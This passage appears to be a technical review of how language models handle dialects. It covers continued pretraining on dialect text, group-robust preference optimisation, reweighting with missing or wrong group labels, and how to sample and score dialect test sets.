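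The choice of dialect text mattered more than the amount. Training only on informal Québec text lowered the score on Québec expressions in eight of nine models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by about 4 points on average, and raised the score on standard expressions in all nine. The researchers suspect that the test's traditional expressions appear mainly in older books. When they removed literature from CroissantLLM's training mix, its score on Québec expressions fell from 33.7 to 28.3, close to its starting score. Forum posts might have helped more on a test of current slang.

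Models that already handled the dialect well had little to gain. Even with formal text, the score on Québec expressions fell by 1.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 2.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so the results may understate what large models could learn.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) trained three models for up to six passes over 87 million tokens of Québec French, with no standard text mixed in. The average score on four standard tasks rose by 13.0 points for Llama 8B and 3.5 for CroissantLLM, but fell by 8.0 for Llama 1B. They conclude that a model needs to be large enough to learn a dialect without forgetting what it already knew. However,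 many of the scores were no better than guessing. For example, Llama 8B rose from 5.8 to 8.9 on a ten-choice test of Québec expressions, where guessing would score about 10.

### Eighteen varieties of English

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then tuned the models to follow instructions, using answers in standard English. The table gives scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks in standard English, and on VALUE, a version of GLUE with its inputs rewritten in African American English.

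| Model | Stage | GLUE, standard English | VALUE, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| | After continued pretraining | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| | After instruction tuning | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| | After continued pretraining | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| | After instruction tuning | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Original | 62.8 | 52.8 |
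| | After continued pretraining | 50.6 | 42.3 |
| | After instruction tuning | 50.8 | 43.7 |

Continued pretraining lowered all six scores, and instruction tuning recovered part of the loss. Every model still ended up scoring 4 to 12 points lower in standard English than it had at the start. Only Qwen had clearly improved in African American English.

The gap between the varieties shrank in all three models, but for different reasons. Gemma got worse in both varieties, and its gap narrowed only because its performance dropped more in standard English, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken the decline for progress.

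Ratios have the same problem. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) divided each model's score for translating Japanese dialects into English by its score for standard Japanese. They report that adding dialect recordings to the training data raised this ratio for speech models. But in one comparison of speech models, the model with the better ratio (0.78 against 0.70) had lower translation scores for both the dialects and standard Japanese. The ratio also partly reflects how the recordings were made, because the standard ones came from a speech synthesiser and the dialect ones from people.

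The DiaLLM results don't show that dialect text caused the losses in standard English, because Painter and colleagues did not compare training on dialect text with training on an equal amount of standard text. Any further pretraining can disrupt a model. Some of the lost ability was also recoverable. Qwen's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 70.0 to 55.9 after continued pretraining, but rose to 74.2 after later training on preferences.

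### Altered standard text

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, did include a comparison with ordinary text. They used no curated dialect text at all. Instead, they continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on web text in standard German, Italian and Arabic, either unaltered or altered in one of four ways:

- changing random letters in some words;
- splitting words into different tokens;
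- replacing random tokens;
- changing spellings according to typical sound differences between related varieties.

They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its hidden states, using only examples in the standard variety. The tasks included recognising what a user was asking a digital assistant to do and identifying the topic of a sentence. Dialect scores improved in 43 of 45 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average, and scores on the standard variety rose by 0.79.

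Much of this gain did not depend on the alterations. In nine of the 45 comparisons, the model was trained on unaltered text, and dialect scores still rose by an average of 2.8 points. Changing random letters raised them by 4.3, while the other alterations did no better than unaltered text. Llama 2's original training included relatively little text in these languages, so further training on the standard variety probably helped with the dialects too.

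Random letter changes helped most in German, where the tested dialects differ from the standard mainly in spelling. The average dialect gain there was 5.7 points, compared with 1.9 for unaltered text. In Arabic, where the dialects also differ more in vocabulary and word forms, the two gains were almost the same.

Standard performance did not improve on every task. When the classifiers labeled details such as times and places in German requests, their score on the standard variety fell from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7. The drop was about as large with unaltered text, so the alterations don't explain it.

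This method may help less with African American English, which lowered accuracy much more than misspellings did in Elle's tests. The classifier scores also don't show whether the model would write better answers to dialect speakers.

### Large gains in the training format

*DialectLLM* reports a much larger improvement, from about 30% to 90% accuracy, but on tests that closely resemble the training data. Its developers generated conversations in nine national varieties of English, using rules that native speakers had checked. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on about 365,000 multiple-choice examples, in which the models had to either identify a conversation's variety or choose the reply that best suited the conversation. The tests used the same two tasks with new conversations.

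On text written or spoken by real people, Qwen's accuracy at naming the variety rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, a substantial gain but only about a third as large. Training a model to choose replies also made it better at naming varieties, but training it to name varieties lowered its accuracy at choosing replies by about 11 points.

Neither task measures whether a model gives more correct answers to dialect speakers, or whether its general ability in standard English has changed.

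### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

A model can learn to understand a dialect without using it in its own replies. In the DiaLLM experiments, the models used almost no dialect features in their writing after continued pretraining or ordinary instruction tuning. The features appeared when the team tuned the models on answers that software had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

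Two people familiar with each variety compared replies to 25 casual prompts from an ordinary Llama model and a dialect-tuned one. Ignoring ties, they judged the dialect-tuned model's replies more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The researchers think Australian features may be too subtle for judges to notice easily.

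Training the models further on preferences or rewards visibly changed their writing but had small and inconsistent effects on their comprehension test scores. A developer who looked only at those scores could miss a large change in the model's writing.

A reward for dialect features can also make the writing less convincing. One method based 80% of the reward on the number of features a classifier detected and the rest on keeping the original meaning. The classifier detected the most features in this method's replies, but when the judges had to choose among three methods, they found those replies the least dialectal. One Qwen model trained this way wrote that some advice helped it make decisions that "align with me core values". Using "me" for "my" is a feature of Northern British English, but it sounds awkward in such a formal phrase.

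### What speakers want

Many speakers don't want a model to copy every feature of their dialect. The native speakers who worked on DialectLLM rejected up to 90% of the listed grammatical features as unsuitable for a model's replies, depending on the variety. When other speakers compared replies that followed this advice with replies that used grammar typical of the dialect's users, they preferred the more restrained replies in 81% of pairs and the others in 4%. They objected to features that sounded exaggerated or too informal, such as the filler word "like".

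None of the nine varieties was African American English, but *Finding A Voice* (2025) tested chatbots that used it. Text chatbots that wrote in African American English did no better with participants than those that wrote in the standard variety, even among speakers of the dialect. In spoken conversations, participants preferred a chatbot with an African American voice. They rated prepared conversations instead of chatting with the systems themselves, so their reactions in real use could differ.

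Poor imitation may explain part of the result for text. When Dunlap and McCoy asked models to write interviews in the dialect, Gemma used "ain't" about three times as often as real speakers did, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it. Dunlap and McCoy worry that a caricature of the dialect could spread as people use models to write more scripts and other content. Better training data could reduce such errors, but some users might still object to a company's chatbot adopting their dialect, even if it did so accurately.

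Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of replies in their own variety, even if not everyone wants them. A survey in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) offered respondents African American English, mainstream English, a setting that users could change themselves, and automatic matching to the user's speech. Automatic matching requires the system to recognise the dialect reliably, and even the best models in the DialectLLM tests named the right national variety only about 70% of the time. With a manual setting, the system doesn't have to guess a user's background.

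In fine-tuning, developers can pair questions in a dialect with answers in the standard variety, so that the model learns to understand the dialect but not to imitate it.

### Whose preferences count

Developers often settle such questions of style by training on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they chose. In this kind of training, a developer who gives a group more weight is weighting its members' judgements rather than text in its dialect.

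Ordinary preference training treats all these judgements as if they came from one typical person. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model then learns an average:

average preference = sum over groups of (group's share of judgements × group's preference)

Suppose 90% of raters always prefer reply A and 10% prefer reply B. The usual reward model turns a 90% preference into a reward difference of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(reward difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1. The model then gives reply B only 1.2% of the time, although 10% of raters prefer it.

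The researchers also prove a minimum distance between the shared reward model and the one that would suit a particular group. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the judgements grows. With two groups, it is nine times as high for the group with 10% of the judgements as for the group with 90%. In an experiment with film reviews, most raters wanted positive replies and a minority wanted concise ones. The model became very positive but did not adapt to the minority's preference for concision.

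Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each group, then choosing the language model that maximises:

the lowest value, over all groups, of (average reward for the group − β × distance from the original model)

This is the max-min objective. In the example with replies A and B, a model trained this way gives each reply half the time if both groups feel equally strongly. The minority gets its preferred reply in 50% of cases instead of 1.2%, while the majority's rate drops from 98.8% to 50%. Across all raters, the average share who get the reply they prefer falls from 89% to 50%. Max-min training ignores the size of each group, so it can leave the majority much worse off when preferences directly conflict.

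Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea without separate reward models. They start from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs of replies themselves. Its loss on one pair is:

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin)))

The margin is the increase in the preferred reply's log-probability over training minus the increase in the rejected reply's. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over all judgements. The group-robust version minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest, using group weights that change gradually, as in group DRO.

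They also add each rater's group to the prompt. This can remove the conflict, because the model can then give reply A to one group and reply B to the other. A dialect speaker's own wording may often be enough for the model to infer their group.

On opinion data from groups around the world, Ramesh and colleagues' method improved results for the worst-served groups and made losses more even across groups. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they describe a version that balances the two aims. Their algorithm samples judgements in proportion to each group's share of the data and scales up the loss for small groups. The loss for a group with 10% of the data is therefore multiplied by 10, in addition to its group-DRO weight. This scaling adds the noise that weighting usually brings.

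Newer methods allow a compromise between optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst group. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the average over groups or raters with an adjustable measure of risk. One such measure averages only over the worst-served fraction. Setting that fraction to 20%, for example, would protect more than the single worst group without counting everyone equally.

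*TPO* (2026) also accounts for changes in the prompts and errors in the recorded preferences. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by making the margin larger, but TPO has a finite best margin, which might reduce overconfidence in a few doubtful judgements. This matters most for a group with few raters. *DARC* (2026) applies its risk limits when the model generates a reply.

The 2024 experiments grouped people by tastes or opinions, so they don't show how well these methods would serve dialect speakers. Giving dialect speakers' judgements more weight could change a model's tone, or how often it replies in their dialect. It probably wouldn't teach the model unfamiliar phrasing, because the DiaLLM comprehension scores depended mostly on earlier stages of training. It might not fix the inconsistent scoring Elle found in reward models either.

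Most of these methods also require each rater's group label. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by inferring the groups from the raters' choices, but these groups may reflect a preference for short or cheerful replies and have little to do with dialect.

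## What if group labels are missing or wrong?

When group labels are wrong, inverse-proportion sampling gives much of the extra weight to texts from other groups. Some training methods need no group labels, but they can give the extra weight to garbled or mislabelled text. Many of their published gains also depended on researchers using group labels to choose settings. For a dialect, the most useful remedy is probably to have speakers label a small sample.

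### Substitutes for a label

Web text rarely comes with labels for its language variety or who wrote it, so a developer has to guess from clues. Different clues miss different people and pose different privacy risks.

| Substitute | What it picks up | Whom it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect classifier | Words and grammar typical of the dialect | Speakers who write close to the standard variety, or unlike the classifier's training text | Low for published text, higher for private messages |
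| Location | Where the writer lives or posts from | Speakers outside the areas where the dialect is common | High, because locations can identify people |
| Name | The writer's likely ethnicity | Speakers whose names are common in other groups | High, because names must stay attached to texts |
| Self-report | What people say they speak | People who don't answer, and the authors of existing web text | Depends on consent and on how securely the developer stores the answers |
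| High loss | Text the model predicts badly | Speakers whose texts happen to be easy to predict | Low, because it needs no personal information |

Names and locations are clues to who someone is rather than how they write. Deas and colleagues point out that many but not all African Americans use African American English, and that some other people use it too. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so a name can suggest the wrong ethnicity. Even when the ethnicity is right, the dialect inferred from it may be wrong. European data protection law also gives extra protection to information that reveals racial or ethnic origin, which could include a guess based on someone's name.

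Developers can avoid guessing by asking people which dialect they speak, without asking about ethnicity. But they can't ask the people who wrote billions of old web pages. Even an accurate answer about a person may be wrong for a particular message, since someone who speaks a dialect at home may write to a chatbot in the standard variety.

For a large web corpus, a dialect classifier is usually the only practical way to label individual texts. Deas and colleagues ran one on pretraining data. Its creators built it from geotagged tweets and census figures for the surrounding neighbourhoods, so it has some of the same weaknesses as location labels. It can also confuse dialects that share features. The judges found that some texts it flagged as African American English were in other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

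Raising the classifier's threshold doesn't fix this, because its most confident flags in C4 were the least reliable. It also leaves very little text. Researchers have often counted a text as African American English only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 80%, but only about 1,000 documents in C4 reached that level, compared with about 60,000 that reached 50%.

Human judges make mistakes too. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, judges rated 21% of the texts in the dialect as unnatural or probably not written by a person, although people had written all of them.

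### What a classifier's mistakes do to the mix

Suppose a developer has 100,000 texts, of which 5% are in the dialect. A classifier catches 80% of the dialect texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 4,000 dialect texts and 4,750 standard ones, so only 46% of the flagged texts are in the dialect. The table shows what happens when the developer gives the flagged texts half the total weight.

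| Texts | Number | Share before weighting | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, flagged | 4,000 | 4% | 22.9% |
| Standard, wrongly flagged | 4,750 | 4.75% | 27.1% |
| Dialect, missed | 1,000 | 1% | 0.55% |
| Standard, not flagged | 90,250 | 90.25% | 49.5% |

The developer wanted half the mix to be in the dialect but got about 23%. Giving the flagged texts more weight can't raise the share to half, because only 46% of the flagged text is in the dialect.

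The mistakes also reduce precision. By the effective sample size formula, this weighting gives the same precision as about 32,000 equally weighted texts. With correct labels, the developer could have reached the same 23% with the precision of about 58,000.

The missed dialect texts now count for about half as much as they did before weighting. The people who wrote them could still benefit if they use the same constructions as the writers whose texts the classifier identified. But classifiers usually miss some kinds of text more than others. If a classifier relies on slang, it will tend to miss people who use the dialect's grammar without the slang, and the weighting will push the model towards a narrower version of the dialect.

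The rarer the dialect, the larger the share of flagged texts that are wrong:

share of flagged texts in the dialect = d × c / (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the dialect's share of the data, c is the share of dialect texts that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. If d falls from 5% to 0.5% with the same classifier, only 7% of the flagged texts are in the dialect. To raise that share to 90%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 of the other texts. For rare dialects, a developer should therefore worry more about false flags than about missed texts.

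### Giving weight to whatever the model finds hard

A different approach uses no group labels and gives more weight to examples with high loss, on the theory that a badly served group will have many of them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) gave this idea a mathematical guarantee in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their version of distributionally robust optimisation considers every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. The developer chooses the smallest group share to protect, which sets the distance large enough to include every group of at least that size. Training minimises the loss under the worst of these reweightings.

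This sounds impossible to compute, but it reduces to a fairly simple formula:

robust loss = C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

The threshold η is the value that minimizes the total. Examples with a loss below η don't affect training, and those above it are weighted in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. C depends on how small a group the method must protect. It is 12.8 for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 26.9 for one that makes up 5%. A larger C tends to raise the threshold, so training concentrates on fewer examples.

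The robust loss is never lower than the average loss of any protected group, whoever its members are, so lowering it limits how badly any of them can do. This limit is close to the worst-off group's actual average loss when losses differ mainly between groups. When losses differ mainly within groups, training may focus on the hardest examples from a group that is already doing well. This is a serious concern for text, where loss depends heavily on subject and spelling as well as dialect.

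Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on African American English. They trained very simple autocomplete models, which predicted each word from the previous one, on 366,361 tweets with varying shares of the dialect. People recruited online retyped tweets with the models' help, and the researchers used their ratings to simulate dissatisfied users leaving and the developer retraining on data from those who remained. Compared with ordinary training, the robust method raised median satisfaction for the dialect group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with standard tweets fell slightly.

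The result is encouraging, but the participants were copying assigned tweets, so they didn't need to speak the dialect. Their comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Modern language models are also much better at predicting both.

Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, is simpler. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as retraining a model after upsampling the examples that an initial model got wrong. If the initial model relies on a misleading clue, such as the background of a photo, its mistakes will include many examples from the group for which that clue fails.

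### When the hard examples are just bad data

High loss can also mean an example is wrong or meaningless. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on every standard text, 3.6 on every dialect text and 7.0 on every garbled web page, and the threshold η is 3.4. The standard texts get no weight, and each garbled page gets 18 times as much weight as a dialect text. If the dialect makes up 5% of the data and garbled pages make up 1%, the garbled pages get 78% of the total weight. The model can't learn to predict them, so their loss stays high and they keep that weight.

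Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that high-loss examples planted by an attacker could easily resemble a minority group. Traditional methods for handling outliers reduce their influence, while this kind of training increases it.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) tested image classifiers after changing some of the training answers at random, for example by labelling a land bird as a water bird. With 30% of the answers wrong in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9% for automatic feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. Group DRO had a correct group label for every photo, but its worst-group accuracy still fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

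The researchers then put all the wrong answers in the minority groups. This could realistically happen with dialects, since raters who don't know a dialect may misjudge it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which human prejudice led to African American English being labelled as toxic disproportionately often.

One method in the comparison, KNN-RAD, is meant to correct each answer using similar examples. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% when 10% of the minority groups' answers were wrong, but 7.5% when 60% were. Accuracy probably fell because, at 60%, most of the similar examples were wrong too, so the "corrections" spread the errors.

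The researchers' own method, POTER, still reached 78.3% at that noise level. It chooses weights by comparing each training photo with a small set of correctly labelled photos, mostly or entirely from the minority groups, rather than by using loss. A training photo gets more weight if it resembles the photos in that set labelled as the same kind of bird. A land bird mislabelled as a water bird doesn't look much like the real water birds, so it gets little weight.

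POTER therefore needs reliable labels for that small set to succeed. Its noise tests also covered only photos. On CivilComments, the one text dataset, the researchers added no errors, and POTER scored 71.0%, slightly below the best competing methods. A developer could try the same idea with dialect text by giving more weight to web pages that resemble genuine samples from speakers, but would have to measure resemblance in dialect, not just in topic.

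### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings. Just Train Twice, for example, has settings for how long to train the first model and how much to upsample the examples it misclassified. Researchers have usually tried several values and kept the ones with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing settings. Calculating that accuracy requires group labels.

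Gourabathina and colleagues tested what happens when settings are chosen without group labels. They chose settings by accuracy on the worst-performing class (for example, the classes might be blond and not blond), which requires only the correct answers. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice and for their own method, MARLA.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Just Train Twice, tuned with group labels (%) | Just Train Twice, tuned without (%) | MARLA, tuned with group labels (%) | MARLA, tuned without (%) |
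|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 81.1 | 48.3 | 85.0 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 69.3 | 51.0 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 72.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. The comparison between tuning with and without labels isn't perfectly controlled, because the scores with labels come from the original paper and those without come from a new run. But the drops are large, and accuracy also dropped on records of heart patients, where Gourabathina and colleagues ran both versions themselves. Worst-group accuracy there was 90.2% with group labels and 67.2% without, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training.

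MARLA lost at most about two points. It starts with an ordinary model and finds held-out examples where the model gives the right answer a low probability. It then looks for a few directions in the model's hidden states along which those examples vary most, and adjusts the answers only along those directions. This restriction seems to matter, because worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1% to 82.0% when the researchers allowed the whole last layer to change.

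These results show that a method can improve worst-group accuracy on standard tests without group labels, but they are harder to apply to a language model. In CelebA, the worst-served group is blond men and blond hair is the rarer answer, so protecting the worst class also helps protect the group. Next-word prediction has no such small set of classes, and both varieties use most of the same words. Gourabathina and colleagues also warn that wrong answers in the data can mislead MARLA, since it too looks for examples the model gets wrong.

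*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) trains without group labels by splitting the data into examples that fit their class well and examples that fit it poorly, then looking for features that work in both parts. The paper states that the method still uses a group-labelled validation set to refit the last layer, tune settings and pick the final model. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. A developer with no group labels can't use the 87.0% figure to predict their own results.

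Developers also commonly have labels for some groups but not others. They might be able to identify African American English but not Appalachian English. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO on an incomplete list of groups can leave a missing group worse off than ordinary training would. But partial labels helped in their test on CivilComments. When they knew which comments mentioned one identity, such as Muslim, but measured accuracy across all identities, group DRO scored between 63% and 67%, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

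Reweighting can't help a group that a filter has removed altogether, because there are no examples left to upweight. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed one group of coloured digits from a training set. Resampling the remaining groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 16.3%. Their own method, which discourages a model from relying on features that differ between groups with the same answer, reached 59.6%. That method works when the feature that sets a group apart is irrelevant to the answer, like the colour of a digit, but it wouldn't teach a model the grammar of a dialect missing from its training data.

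### What a small labelled sample can do

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) proves a limit on how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is fair to the groups as labelled. Roughly, the more the labelled groups differ from the true ones, the weaker the guarantee, so the result can help in judging how accurate the labels need to be.

In the earlier example, 54% of the flagged texts aren't in the dialect. Even if the dialect texts that the classifier caught are typical of the dialect, the model's error rate on the dialect could differ from its error rate on the flagged texts by as much as 54 percentage points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. If only 5% of the flagged texts weren't in the dialect, the difference could be at most 5 points.

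The same paper introduces two training methods with guarantees for the true groups. Both train for a range of possible true groups instead of treating the labels as correct, so the developer needs some idea of how often the labels are wrong.

A small sample can provide that. Suppose dialect speakers check 400 flagged texts and find that 46% are in the dialect. The true figure is then probably between 41% and 51%, which is precise enough to show that the classifier needs work. Estimating how many dialect texts it missed is harder. A sample of 1,000 unflagged texts would contain only about 11 in the dialect, and could easily contain 5 or 18 by chance. If the true number missed is 1,000, the developer's estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 450 to 1,600.

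A labelled sample can also correct a classifier's confidence, so that 70% of the texts it assigns a 70% probability of being in the dialect are in it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images with no record of details such as the patient's age or the image quality. Its method, CAPRA, predicts these details from the image, adjusts the predicted probabilities using a small labelled set, and gives less weight to uncertain predictions.

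Adding CAPRA to five training methods on three datasets raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 1 to 18 points. In the other, on chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and accuracy averaged over the possible answers fell by 8.5. Some of the largest gains were for a version of group DRO that started with very poor results, so a developer with a better starting point should expect smaller gains. The approach has a privacy advantage, because only the people in the small labelled set have to share personal details.

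For a modest collection of text, the best solution may be to have speakers check every flagged text. In the example, they would read 8,750 texts instead of 100,000, which would take about 146 hours at a minute each. If the checks are accurate, the developer would have 4,000 confirmed dialect texts. Giving those half the total weight would make the mix just over 50% dialect, compared with 23% without the checks. The 1,000 missed texts would still lose weight, so it would be worth checking some unflagged texts from sources where speakers are likely to write.

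Nobody can check a web corpus this way, but the confirmed texts could help train a better classifier. The developer could also rely more on collections with trustworthy labels. For example, the interview transcripts that Deas and colleagues used to test filters come from a project that set out to record speakers of African American English, so their dialect labels don't depend on a classifier.

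## How should a test set be sampled and scored?

In a test set, the proportion of questions in a minority dialect should usually be far higher than the dialect's share of users. Oversampling is safer in testing than in training because it affects only the precision of each dialect's score, not the model.

Deciding how to combine the groups' scores is harder, because developers use the combined score to choose between models. The right way to combine them depends on whose errors matter most, which no sampling method can determine.

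### How to divide 2,000 questions

Suppose a tester can use at most 2,000 questions and 2% of users write in the dialect. The model's true accuracy is 70% in the dialect and 80% in the standard variety, so its average accuracy is 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 80 = 79.8%.

Proportional sampling gives the dialect 40 questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 7.2 points. The tester could easily measure 63% or 77%, so they couldn't say with any confidence that dialect speakers get worse answers. With 1,000 questions in each variety, the standard error on the dialect score falls to 1.4 points.

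Weighting the two scores by prevalence turns the equal sample's raw score of 75% back into 79.8%. The standard error of this weighted average is:

√(0.02² × 0.21 / 1,000 + 0.98² × 0.16 / 1,000) = 1.2 points

Under proportional sampling, the sampling error of the overall average was 0.9 points. It rises because the standard variety accounts for 98% of the average, and its score now comes from 1,000 questions instead of 1,960. An allocation between these two would increase the error even less.

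| Dialect questions out of 2,000 | Standard error on the dialect score (points) | Standard error on the gap (points) | Standard error on the weighted average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (proportional) | 7.2 | 7.3 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 (equal) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.24 |

Increasing the number of dialect questions from 40 to 400 cuts the error on the dialect score by two-thirds and raises the error on the average by only 9%.

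The estimate of the dialect's prevalence doesn't have to be exact. If 4% of users wrote in the dialect, the true average would be 79.6%, and a tester who assumed 2% would be off by only 0.2 points. The error in the average equals the error in the prevalence multiplied by the gap between the groups' scores, and both are usually small.

### Neyman's allocation rule

Neyman's rule gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of questions by making each group's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For answers scored right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)), which is 0.46 for the dialect here and 0.40 for the standard variety. The rule gives the dialect 46 questions, only six more than proportional sampling would.

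If the tester instead wants to measure the gap between the two varieties, their sizes no longer matter, and each sample should be proportional to its variety's standard deviation. This gives the dialect 1,068 questions.

The best sample size for each group also depends on what its questions cost. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) divide each group's sample size by the square root of the cost of one question. If a dialect question costs four times as much as a standard one, perhaps because a dialect speaker has to write it, the best ratio of dialect to standard questions is half what it would be if they cost the same.

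A tester rarely knows the standard deviations in advance, and estimates from a small pilot can be far off. A model with 80% accuracy answers all five questions in a pilot correctly about a third of the time. The measured standard deviation is then zero, so the rule would assign that group no more questions. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, rules that relied on small pilots sometimes had more than ten times the squared error of the ideal allocation. Their own method repeatedly draws a plausible standard deviation for each group and uses these values to choose the next question, so it keeps sampling groups whose standard deviations are still uncertain. On online comments, its squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal samples from each group.

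*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional samples by default, and Neyman's rule only when the tester can predict the model's performance well. That advice is for measuring an overall average. For a dialect test, a fixed and generous dialect share is simpler than either. Adjusting that share more precisely gains little when the test is scored by accuracy, because the standard deviation only falls from 0.5 at 50% accuracy to 0.3 at 90%.

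### Groups too small to sample

For some dialects, a tester can find only a few dozen questions. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, give regional dialects as one example of this problem. Their solution combines a group's own score with a prediction based on how the model does on other groups:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × predicted score, where w = A / (A + σ²)

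Here σ is the standard error of the group's own score, and A is the square of the typical gap between a group's true score and its predicted score. Suppose the prediction for the dialect is 78% and predictions are typically off by 5 points, so A is 25. If the dialect scores 70% on 40 questions, w is 0.32 and the estimate is 75.4%. The same score on 400 questions raises w to 0.83 and lowers the estimate to 71.4%.

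Fogliato and colleagues tested this on four small language models and a range of question sets. On average, the squared error was 30% lower than when they used each group's own score.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) estimates how well a model performs for people who belong to several groups at once. Its sample of 5,000 hospital patients included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. The method estimates the model's score for such a group partly from its scores for women, older patients and Hispanic patients. This was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Researchers can use the same approach to check whether a factor such as poor audio quality explains a gap in speech recognition. *DEPART* (2026) similarly pools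 scores across languages and benchmarks, because many of its combinations have only one result.

Pooling pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest, which is a serious drawback for dialects. If the model's true accuracy on the dialect is 70%, the pooled estimate from 40 questions will average 75.4%, and a 10-point gap will look like one of 4.6 points. The pooled estimate is still closer to the truth than the raw score, with a typical error of 5.9 points instead of 7.2, but it usually overstates the model's accuracy on the dialect.

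In the extreme case, the tester drops the group's own score and uses only the prediction. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), this improves the estimate only if the group's true score is less than one standard error from the prediction. Here the true score is 8 points from the prediction and the standard error is 7.2, so dropping the dialect's own score would make the estimate worse. A tester who publishes a pooled estimate should publish the raw score beside it.

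### Why the lowest score is too low

Testers often report the score of the lowest-scoring group. When there are many groups, this exaggerates how badly that group does, because its score is usually low partly by chance.

Suppose the tester divides the 2,000 questions equally among 20 dialects, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on each. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 72.5%. With five dialects and the same 100 questions each, the lowest score would average about 75.3%. Adding more dialects to the test would therefore make the model seem less fair.

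Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every common summary of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst scores. For the variance of the scores, they give the exact size of the bias:

expected variance of measured scores = variance of true scores + average squared standard error

In the example with 20 dialects, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance will average 16. The tester can subtract the average squared standard error to correct this.

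Testers often put an interval around the corrected figure by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the result changes. Redrawing adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. In a simulation with 100 groups of equal accuracy, uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance, while intervals with both corrections contained it 99.7% of the time.

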